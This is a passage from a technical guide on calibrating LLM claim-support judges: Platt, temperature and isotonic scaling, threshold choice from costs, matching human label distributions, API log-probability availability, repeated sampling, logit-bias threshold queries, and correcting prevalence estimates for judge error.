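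*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of support. It sorts the labelled claims by score and merges neighbours that break this rule. For example, five claims might have scores of 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.97, with correct labels of no, yes, no, yes and yes. The claim at 0.6 is supported and the one at 0.7 isn't, so isotonic regression gives both the average of their labels, 0.5. The corrected scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. With so few claims, the 0 and the 1s are too extreme.

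### How much labelled data is enough?

Temperature scaling estimates one number and Platt scaling two, so a few hundred labelled claims are a reasonable start for either. Isotonic regression can fit many separate steps, so a common rule of thumb is to use it only with at least about 1,000 labelled cases. The number of claims with the rarer label matters most. If 90% of claims are supported, 500 labelled claims include only about 50 unsupported ones.

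Platt scaling has also done well in direct comparisons with isotonic regression. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), a verifier scored each answer by the share of its checked claims that passed. On 484 held-out answers, Platt scaling lowered the ECE from 0.111 to 0.060 and isotonic regression to 0.088. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tested models on mathematics. When Llama 3.1 8B judged whether its own answers were correct, the confidence intervals of the two methods overlapped on all three sets of questions.

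Checking the result takes more labels than fitting it. If a bin contains 100 claims and 80 are supported, the true share could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%. When scores are saturated, the middle bins may contain few claims. If 5% of claims score between 0.1 and 0.9, the user has to label about 2,000 claims to get 100 in that range.

Extreme saturation can make the correction useless, however many labels there are. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that models answering scientific questions put nearly all their probability on one token. The remaining differences were mostly noise, so no temperature could turn them into useful scores. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) found something similar in models that check the work of AI agents. Most of their scores were at the top of the scale, and Platt scaling gave equal scores the same corrected value.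 The judges that Gulati and Wunder studied were also saturated, but their scores still ranked answers well. Computing AUROC before fitting a correction shows whether the scores still rank answers well.

### Why the ranking stays the same

AUROC depends only on which claim in each pair scores higher. Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, so it preserves that order and doesn't change the AUROC. The same is true of Platt scaling if its slope *a* is positive, as it was in all 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026).

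*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) shows this in question answering. On TruthfulQA, temperature scaling cut the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.386 to 0.154, while its AUROC stayed at 0.794. On TriviaQA, however, the reported AUROC fell from 0.532 to 0.505, possibly because those answers had several tokens. Rescaling the token scores before combining them can reorder whole answers, which can't happen with a single yes or no.

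Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly by creating ties. In the five-claim example, it turns the one wrongly ordered pair into a tie, which raises the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.92 on the claims used to fit it. On new claims, it could also tie pairs that were in the right order. It never puts a wrongly ordered pair in the right order, so a user who needs a better ranking has to change the judge or the prompt.

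### Why a correction may fail on new sources

A corrected score depends on how common supported claims were in the labelled data. Suppose half the labelled claims were supported, and a corrected score of 0.8 accurately meant an 80% chance of support, or odds of 4 to 1. If the judge then checks a system with 90% of its claims supported, the odds before reading any claim are 9 to 1 instead of even. If nothing else has changed, a score of 0.8 now means odds of 36 to 1, or a 97% chance of support. For a system with 20% of its claims supported, the same score means even odds.

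Jev's scores were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others. These errors offset each other when Guo and colleagues pooled all their benchmarks, so its ECE was only 0.047. Within a single benchmark, its mean probability typically differed from the true share of failures by 12.5 percentage points. Guo and colleagues also tried estimating each benchmark's share of failures from the scores, without labels, but this made the verdicts worse.

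The fitted numbers in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* show how much the correction itself can vary. For Llama 3.1 8B's judgments of its own answers, Platt scaling gave these values on the three sets of mathematics questions. The last column applies them to the log-odds of a score of 0.98:

| Question set | *a* | *b* | 0.98 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
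| Second | 0.57 | −1.74 | 0.62 |
| Third | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.93 |

The value of *a* hardly changed, but *b* did. If entailment judges behave the same way, a user who moves to a new kind of source could keep *a* and estimate only *b* from a small labelled sample. This won't always work, since *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that temperatures fitted on one dataset also generalise poorly to others.

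Changing the prompt can invalidate a correction too. When Warr and colleagues reversed the order in which their prompt described the answers "true" and "false", the share of correct reports that Gemma 3 wrongly flagged rose from 16.3% to 71.1%. A correction is therefore safe to reuse only with the same model, prompt and kind of source, and even then it needs occasional rechecking on newly labelled examples.

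### Choosing a threshold from the costs

With a calibrated score, the user can calculate the best threshold from the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is supported, *C<sub>A</sub>* the cost of accepting an unsupported claim, and *C<sub>R</sub>* the cost of rejecting a supported one. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C<sub>A</sub>*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *pC<sub>R</sub>*. Accepting is cheaper when

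$$(1-p)\,C_A < p\,C_R, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C_A}{C_A + C_R}$$

If a wrong acceptance is four times as bad as a wrong rejection, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. At *p* = 0.75, for example, the expected loss is 0.25 × 4 = 1 for accepting and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for rejecting.

The formula doesn't work with uncorrected scores. If the judge's log-odds must be multiplied by 0.4, a corrected score of 0.8 corresponds to an original score of 0.97. Someone who accepted every claim with an original score above 0.8 would accept some claims that have only a 64% chance of being supported.

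We can also include the option of human review. Suppose a review carries 0.4 times the loss of a wrong rejection, and the reviewer is always right. Accepting has a lower expected loss than a review when 4(1 − *p*) is below 0.4, so when *p* is above 0.9. Rejecting has a lower expected loss than a review when *p* is below 0.4. The reviewer should therefore see the claims between 0.4 and 0.9. This range isn't centred on 0.5 because a wrong acceptance carries four times the loss of a wrong rejection.

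Someone with very few labels can skip calibration and search for a threshold directly. Guo and colleagues did this with ten labelled cases per benchmark and raised Jev's median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793. But the same method lowered F1 by 0.025 on benchmarks with more trustworthy labels, so a threshold chosen from ten labels isn't reliably better than the default of 0.5.

### Does the score match how people divide?

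A perfectly calibrated score can still be wrong about how many annotators would accept each claim. Suppose 100 claims all score 0.8. Each claim might divide annotators 80 to 20, or everyone might accept 80 of the claims and reject the other 20. If one random annotator labels each claim, about 80 labels will be "yes" in both cases. Distinguishing the two cases requires more than one annotator to label the same claim.

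*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of several thousand natural language inference items. The best models of the time had nearly solved the items that people agreed on, but did little better than random guessing on the items that people disagreed on.

Lee, An and Thorne (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, compared these labels with the output of early instruction-following models. They estimated each model's distribution over the answers from token probabilities and, separately, from how often the model gave each answer when sampled repeatedly. When GPT-3's text-davinci-003 answered with a number, the two estimates were about equally far from the human labels. In most cases, the model put roughly 98% or more of its probability on one answer, while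 people were often divided.

A model can also come close to the human distribution for the wrong reason. Lee and colleagues measured Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, on the 100 most disputed items in ChaosNLI. Stable Vicuna had the smallest distance of any model, 0.189, compared with 0.435 for text-davinci-003, but it was also the least accurate model there. It was close to the human distribution because it was unsure about nearly everything, including the items people were unsure about.

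Newer reasoning models are better at choosing the majority's answer than at matching the rest of the distribution of human labels. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the first-token probabilities of seven such models with ChaosNLI's labels, before and after the models reasoned. Reasoning moved the probabilities closer to the human labels in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers then gave each model the others' reasoning. On the part of ChaosNLI with the most varied texts, the choice of reasoning explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy, but only 8.7% of the variation in distance from the human distribution. The choice of model reading it explained 83.3% of the variation in distance.

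Combining many models doesn't solve the problem either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) collected hard labels from 32 models and used the share of models choosing each answer to estimate the human distribution. They calculated that this estimate was as good as one from 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen annotators on the three parts of ChaosNLI. Different models make many of the same mistakes, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would match no more than about four annotators. Asking four or five people would therefore be a better way to find out how people divide on a claim.

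People also give more varied answers than models when asked how likely a conclusion is. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), pooling several models' answers brought them closer to the human distribution, but not as close as one group of people was to another. Models tended to reason for longer on items that people disagreed about, with a correlation of up to 0.50, so reasoning length might help to find ambiguous claims.

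### What probabilities add to hard labels

A score that doesn't match the annotators' votes exactly can still give some information about them. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to write out a probability for every possible label of a text, then compared these probabilities with the single most likely label. The texts were news sentences from a dataset on media bias, online comments that might be hate speech, and reports of protests, so none of the tasks was entailment.

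The probabilities were closer to the annotators' votes than the hard labels were in all six comparisons. For the news sentences, the divergence from the votes was 0.130 to 0.162 for the probabilities and 0.259 to 0.303 for the hard labels. Part of this gain is automatic, because a hard label puts all the probability on one answer, and any spread will usually be closer to a divided vote. More convincing evidence is that, among sentences a model labelled "factual", those with a higher probability usually had more annotators who agreed with the label. The same was true of "writer's opinion", but not of "mixed".

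Wang and Li also used the probabilities to estimate how labels varied between groups of texts, such as news from different kinds of outlet. Used alone, the probabilities gave smaller errors than hard labels in only five of nine comparisons. When they corrected both with a sample of human labels, the probabilities were better in all nine.

A user can apply the same kind of correction to the share of a system's claims that are supported:

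$$\text{estimated share} = \text{mean score of all claims} + \text{mean of (label} - \text{score) in the labelled sample}$$

A label is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one. Suppose the mean score of 10,000 claims is 0.90. In a random sample of 300 of them, the mean score is 0.91, but people label only 84% as supported. The sample's scores are 0.07 too high on average, so subtracting 0.07 from 0.90 gives an estimate that 83% of all the claims are supported. The scores don't have to be calibrated for this correction to work, but better scores make the estimate more precise.

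### How much of the claim is supported?

Under the usual rule, one wrong detail makes the whole claim unsupported, so a support score isn't designed to measure how much of the claim the source supports. An answer with one wrong detail out of ten and an answer with nine wrong should both score near 0. Giving the first answer 0.9 would go against the judge's instructions.

It is better to split the answer into single claims, judge each one and report the share that are supported. The evaluation tool RAGAS does this for answers based on retrieved documents (*GSAR*, 2026).

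If each claim's score is calibrated, the mean score is the expected share of claims that are supported. For an answer containing four claims with scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, we should expect 76% of the claims to be supported, whether or not the judge's errors are related. The chance that all four are supported is much lower. If the claims are independent, it is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 23%.

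The share depends on how the software splits the answer. In the council example with the wrong day, counting the five details separately gives 80%, but combining the four correct ones into a single claim gives 50%. Two systems' shares are comparable only if the same method split their answers.

Counting every claim equally can also hide serious errors, because a wrong drug dose lowers the share no more than a wrong page number does. *GSAR* makes a similar objection to existing measures, which give a claim backed by a checked value the same weight as one backed by general knowledge. Users can give important claims more weight, but they should choose the weights before seeing the results and also report the unweighted share.

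## What can be measured when the model returns only a label?

Several of the most capable commercial models don't give users token probabilities, so a judge built on them returns only a yes or a no. Users can recover some of the missing information by asking the same question several times, by asking the model to state a probability, or by using a setting that makes one answer less likely. Knowing how often the judge is wrong can be enough to estimate an average over many claims.

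### Which services return token probabilities?

OpenAI's API can return up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position with their log probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, but not every model accepts the request. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the log-probability settings unless the reasoning effort is "none". A judge can therefore still get a support score from GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna if it answers without reasoning first. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol return no token probabilities because they lack the "none" setting.

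The feature has been unreliable on some older models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the generated token, but requests for two or more alternatives caused a server error. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4. The generated token's probability is enough for a rough score if almost all the probability falls on yes and no.

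Anthropic has a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns an empty field for them. Anthropic refers users to Claude's own interface for some other missing features, such as prompt caching, but not for log-probabilities.

Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explained that Vertex AI used to return log-probabilities for up to 20 alternatives per token. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* then began to get an error message that Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro didn't support them. When J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, someone who appears to work for Google replied that it was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities.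 J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but since September 18, 2026, Google has limited the 2.5 models to people who had used them before (Google, 2026). The reply didn't cover Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in October.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read all its logits. The table also lists the sampling temperature, because some of the substitutes depend on it:

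| Model | Token probabilities | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | No setting |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna (reasoning off) | Up to 20 per position | 0 to 2 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | None | Only 1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | None | Setting ignored |
| Open-weight model on own hardware | All | Any |

The Gemini temperatures come from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 always has the option to reason before answering because users can't turn off its thinking, and Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject prefilled replies.

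### What a single label leaves out

A judge that returns only labels has a fixed balance between false positives and false negatives. A user who finds it too lenient can't raise a threshold and has to reword the prompt, which may unpredictably change the verdicts on other claims.

Labels also don't rank claims that received the same answer. Suppose a judge accepts 850 of 1,000 claims, and 60 of those 850 are unsupported. A reviewer with time to check 85 claims can only pick at random from the accepted ones, and will find about six of the 60. With a good ranking, like those the support scores gave in Gulati and Wunder's tests, the reviewer could find many more.

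### Asking the same question several times

The most direct substitute is to send the same prompt several times and count the yes answers. If the model's yes probability is *p* and the software draws *K* independent answers, the share of yes answers is an estimate of *p* with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

The error falls slowly, because halving it takes four times as many calls:

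| True yes probability | Standard error, 10 samples | Standard error, 100 samples | Chance that 10 samples all say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.050 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.126 | 0.040 | 11% |
| 0.98 | 0.044 | 0.014 | 82% |
| 0.999 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 99% |

Even the small standard errors in the bottom rows are too large to distinguish claims when a judge is saturated, with yes probabilities all close to 1. Suppose every supported claim has a yes probability of 0.999 and every unsupported one has 0.98. The token probabilities would separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Ten samples per claim would give an AUROC of only 0.59, because most claims in both groups would get ten yes answers. For a claim with a yes probability of 0.98, a user needs 149 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one no.

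A model can answer yes ten times out of ten even if its yes probability is well below 1. A yes probability of 0.75 would produce this result about 6% of the time, yet the standard error formula gives 0 whenever the share of yes answers is 1.

A user can run a few hundred claims twice to find out whether repeated sampling is worthwhile. If the model answers yes to a claim with probability *p*, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 32% when *p* is 0.8 and about 4% when it is 0.98. If hardly any verdicts change, more runs won't add much. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, between 10% and 14% of verdicts changed, so a few more runs would probably have revealed some of the doubtful claims.

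### Why the temperature has to be 1

The share of yes answers estimates the support score only if the software samples at a temperature of 1. At any other temperature *T*, the software divides the log-odds by *T*. For a claim with a score of 0.8, a temperature of 0.5 changes the odds of a yes from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, so the judge returns yes 94% of the time instead of 80%. At a temperature of 0, it always returns yes for this claim.

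Higher temperatures have the opposite effect, which can help with a saturated judge. At a temperature of 2, odds of 49 to 1 (a score of 0.98) become 7 to 1, and the chance of ten yes answers in a row falls from 82% to 26%. The user then doubles the estimated log-odds to return to the original scale. But a high temperature also makes other tokens more likely, so more replies will be neither yes nor no.

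Claude's newer models only accept a temperature of 1, which is the right setting for sampling. But Anthropic also fixes *top-p* at 0.99 on these models, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.99. If "Yes" alone has a probability of at least 0.99, "No" will never appear in the samples.

When the model reasons before it answers, the share of yes answers estimates the sum described earlier, over lines of reasoning, and not the score of a direct answer.

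Ten separate calls cost ten times as much as one. In Do Rosario and Atef's test, that would raise the price of GPT-6 Astra from $8.93 to about $89 per 1,000 claims. OpenAI's interface has a setting that returns up to 128 answers to one request, if the model supports that setting. Anthropic's compatibility layer allows only one answer per request.

Researchers have sampled judges in this way since 2023. G-Eval rates a text by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. GPT-4 didn't provide those probabilities at the time, so G-Eval sampled 20 answers at a temperature of 1 and used the frequency of each rating instead.

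SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced the same year, instead averages verdicts over repeated answers from the model being checked. It has the model answer the original question several more times and asks a judge whether each new answer supports a given sentence from the first one. The average measures how consistently the model repeats a statement, so the method can be used without a source document. But it doesn't show how sure the judge is about any one verdict.

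### Asking the model to state a probability

A user can also ask the judge to write a number, such as the probability that the source supports the claim. This *verbalised confidence* takes only one call and works with any model that can write. The prompt should ask for the probability of support, not for confidence in the answer, because 90% confidence means a support score of 0.9 if the answer is "Yes" but 0.1 if it is "No".

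*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports that stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities when a judge had to choose the better of two chatbot responses. The average calibration error was 0.12 when the judge stated the probability that the first response was better, and 0.27 for token probabilities.

This result comes from choosing between responses, which is a different task from checking a claim against a source, so it may not carry over. It is also unclear which model supplied the token probabilities. The study's main judge was GPT-5, but users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* report that requesting token probabilities from GPT-5 models returns an error.

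Earlier results on question answering are mixed. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that chat models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their answer probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that models tended to overstate their confidence, and that methods with access to the model's internals predicted errors somewhat better than methods without it (AUROC 0.605 versus 0.522).

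Rescaling can often fix poor calibration in stated probabilities, as it can in token scores. Ties are harder to fix, because no rescaling can separate claims with the same stated probability. They arise because models tend to use only a few round numbers. Landesberg's judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 59.8% of the 7,000 pairs of responses were tied. Asking several times and averaging the numbers may break some ties.

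### Comparing claims in pairs

Ties become much rarer when the judge compares two items directly. Landesberg asked GPT-5 which response was better in each of the same 7,000 pairs, with ties allowed, and it declared a tie in only 3.9% of them. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 had given both responses the same score when rating them separately, even though the reference ratings favoured one. When it compared the responses directly, it chose one in 97.9% of these pairs, and 78.5% of its choices were right.

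A user could rank accepted claims in the same way, by asking the judge which of two claims has better support in its source. No one seems to have tested this for entailment, and the gains in Landesberg's study were less consistent when the judge had to pick the best of four responses with a limited number of calls. Comparing every pair among 100 claims would take 4,950 calls, though a sorting algorithm would need fewer than 600. Showing each pair in both orders, to cancel any position bias, doubles the number of calls.

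### Testing the hidden score against a threshold

*Token bias*, called `logit_bias` in OpenAI's interface, can reveal more about a hidden score than the label alone. It adds a number chosen by the user to a token's logit before the software picks the next token. OpenAI allows values from −100 to 100.

Plaud and colleagues used this setting to test whether a hidden support score is above a chosen threshold. Without any bias, a judge at a temperature of 0 says yes when the logit of "Yes" is at least as high as that of "No", which means a score of at least 0.5. A negative bias on "Yes" makes the answer harder to give, so the judge needs a higher score to say yes. For a threshold *t*, the right bias is

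$$b = -\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of 0.9, the bias is −ln 9, or −2.20. Suppose the "Yes" logit exceeds the "No" logit by 3.0 for one claim and by 1.5 for another, giving hidden scores of 0.95 and 0.82. The bias reduces the differences to 0.80 and −0.70, so the judge returns "Yes" for the first claim and "No" for the second. Without the bias, it would have returned "Yes" for both.

| Threshold | Bias on "Yes" |
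|---|---|
| 0.1 | +2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −2.20 |
| 0.99 | −4.60 |
| 0.999 | −6.91 |

The test assumes that the model can answer only with the two biased tokens. If the user lowers "Yes" by 6.91, the model may instead write " Yes" with a leading space, or start a sentence with "The". The user can prevent this by raising both answers by a large amount while keeping the difference between them. For a threshold of 0.9, the user could add 50 to "No" and 47.80 to "Yes", which makes any other token very unlikely.

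A fixed bias lets a user choose the balance between the two kinds of error even though the score stays hidden. Each call returns one label, and if the bias sets the threshold at 0.9, that label shows whether the score is at least 0.9. Two calls per claim, with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, sort claims into those to reject, review and accept. With more calls, the user can narrow down the score by *binary search*, where each label rules out half of the remaining range.

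### Where threshold queries work

Few current services support threshold queries, which need both token bias and a temperature of 0, because at a temperature of 1 the answer is partly random. GPT-6 Sol and Luna have a temperature setting only when reasoning is off, but they can also return token probabilities in that mode, so users rarely need threshold queries. GPT-6 Astra has no temperature setting. OpenAI doesn't list token bias among the settings that GPT-6 users must remove, but warns elsewhere that newer reasoning models don't accept every setting.

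A service may also ignore the setting without reporting an error, as Anthropic's compatibility layer does. Every threshold query would then return the ordinary label, so the results would look plausible but be meaningless. To check, the user can send the same claim twice, limiting each reply to one token, with a bias of +100 on "Yes" the first time and −100 the second. If both replies are the same, the setting has no effect.

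### Measuring a judge with one query per claim

One threshold query gives little information about a single claim, but many of them can show how good a judge's hidden scores are. Plaud and colleagues make one query about each labelled case, with a threshold picked at random. The method is easiest to follow with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the score and the label, where the label is 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported.

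Take an unsupported claim with a hidden score of 0.8. Its Brier score is 0.8² = 0.64. The software picks a threshold *T* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the judge says yes, the software records 2*T*, and if it says no, the software records 0. A threshold of 0.3 gives a yes and a value of 0.6, while a threshold of 0.9 gives a no and a value of 0. Over all possible thresholds, the recorded values average

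$$\int_0^{0.8} 2t\,dt = 0.8^2 = 0.64$$

For a supported claim, the software records 2(1 − *T*) when the judge returns no and 0 when it returns yes. Over the random thresholds *T*, these values average (1 − *s*)² for a claim with score *s*. Each value is a poor estimate for its own claim, but the average over a dataset is unbiased. The random thresholds add at most 1/3 to the variance per claim. For 1,000 labelled claims, that adds no more than 0.018 to the standard error if nothing else varies.

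The log loss is harder to estimate this way because confident mistakes make the recorded values vary widely. If a supported claim has a hidden score of 0.01, the extra variance is 78, compared with 0.5 for a score of 0.5. Plaud and colleagues therefore recommend choosing thresholds near 0 and 1 more often and weighting the answers to compensate. Their distribution puts 18% of thresholds within 0.02 of 0 or 1, compared with 4% when all values are equally likely. The choice of distribution matters for entailment judges if their scores cluster near 0 and 1 as much as other judges' scores do.

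The researchers also estimate calibration error, but hiding the scores makes this much less efficient. Their analysis suggests that reducing the estimate's mean squared error to a tenth takes about 32 times as many labelled cases when the scores are visible, and about 316 times as many when they are hidden and each case gets one threshold query. Simulations gave similar rates.

### Temperature scaling without the scores

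The same queries can be used for temperature scaling. The software uses the recorded answers to estimate the log loss at each possible temperature, then chooses the temperature with the lowest estimated loss. It doesn't need to call the model again.

Plaud and colleagues tested this on BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about short passages, and on MMLU, where they turned each four-choice question into four true-or-false ones. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and hid the probabilities to imitate a closed service. With 1,024 labelled questions and one query per example, the method achieved on average over 98% of the improvement from ordinary temperature scaling. Reconstructing each score from repeated queries did about as well, but took five or six queries per example.

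Answering BoolQ questions is similar to checking claims against a source, but the method hasn't been tested on entailment or on a commercial service. Plaud and colleagues haven't proved that the fitted temperature approaches the best one as the data grows, although it did well in their tests.

Temperature scaling doesn't change any ordinary label, but the fitted temperature helps the user choose a bias. Suppose the judge should accept a claim only if its chance of support is above 0.8. If the fitted temperature is 2.5, a chance of 0.8 corresponds to hidden log-odds of 2.5 × ln 4, or 3.47. The user sets a bias of −3.47 on "Yes" and then needs only one call per new claim.

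### Correcting an average for the judge's errors

Someone who only wants the share of supported claims can correct the judge's answer without any scores. As before, let *a* be the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and *r* the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. If the true share of supported claims is θ, the share that the judge accepts is

$$q = a\theta + (1-r)(1-\theta)$$

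The first term counts supported claims that the judge accepts, and the second counts unsupported ones that it accepts by mistake. Solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{q + r - 1}{a + r - 1}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of a system's claims, and earlier tests showed that it accepts 90% of supported claims and rejects 70% of unsupported ones. The estimated share of claims that are actually supported is (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5 / 0.6, or 83%. The 80% figure is too low because the judge wrongly rejects more claims (8.3% of the total) than it wrongly accepts (5%).

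These rates also give the chance that a claim is supported after the judge answers yes or no. The judge accepts 80% of claims, and 75% of all claims are both accepted and supported, so an accepted claim has a 94% chance of being supported. It rejects the other 20%, and 8.3% of all claims are rejected but supported, so a rejected claim still has a 42% chance. Both figures would change for a system with a different share of supported claims.

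Epidemiologists have used the same correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges, together with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new claims as on the labelled ones. This assumption often fails when the new claims come from another kind of system, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo in Godbole and Jia's tests. In the example above, if the judge is right about only 60% of the new unsupported claims, the true share is 80%, the same as the uncorrected number.

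The formula sometimes gives an impossible result, which can reveal the problem. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones. If it accepted 95% of a system's claims, the formula would estimate that 108% of them were supported. A judge with those rates shouldn't accept more than about 90% of any large set, so its error rates must be different for this system.

### How uncertain the corrected average is

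The corrected share is less certain than the judge's own number, because *a* and *r* are estimates too. Suppose the judge checks *n* claims, and a separate labelled set used to measure its error rates has *m*<sub>1</sub> supported and *m*<sub>0</sub> unsupported claims. The standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{a+r-1}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{\theta^2 a(1-a)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 r(1-r)}{m_0}}$$

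If the judge in the example checks 1,000 claims, and its error rates are measured on 250 supported and 50 unsupported claims, the corrected estimate of 83% has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points. Its 95% interval runs from about 76% to 91%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 77.5% to 82.5% and would not contain the corrected estimate.

Judging more claims would barely reduce the standard error. Even with an unlimited number, it would still be 3.2 points because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 300 labelled claims. A poor judge increases the error because the formula divides by *a* + *r* − 1. If the judge were right about only 60% of each class, that divisor would be 0.2, and any error in the judge's acceptance rate would be multiplied by five.

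If people can label claims from the system being measured, the correction described earlier for scores is a better choice, with each yes counted as 1 and each no as 0. With 300 of the 1,000 claims labelled, the standard error would be 2.1 points instead of 3.8, and the user wouldn't have to assume that error rates carry over from other data.

In this example, the judge adds almost nothing to the labels. The 300 labels alone would give a standard error of 2.2 points. With a judge that was correct on 95% of each class, the combined estimate would have a standard error of 1.6 points. For a single system, it is therefore worth calculating whether the judge improves on a plain human sample. The correction based on known error rates is more useful for someone who must measure many similar systems and can't label a new sample for each.
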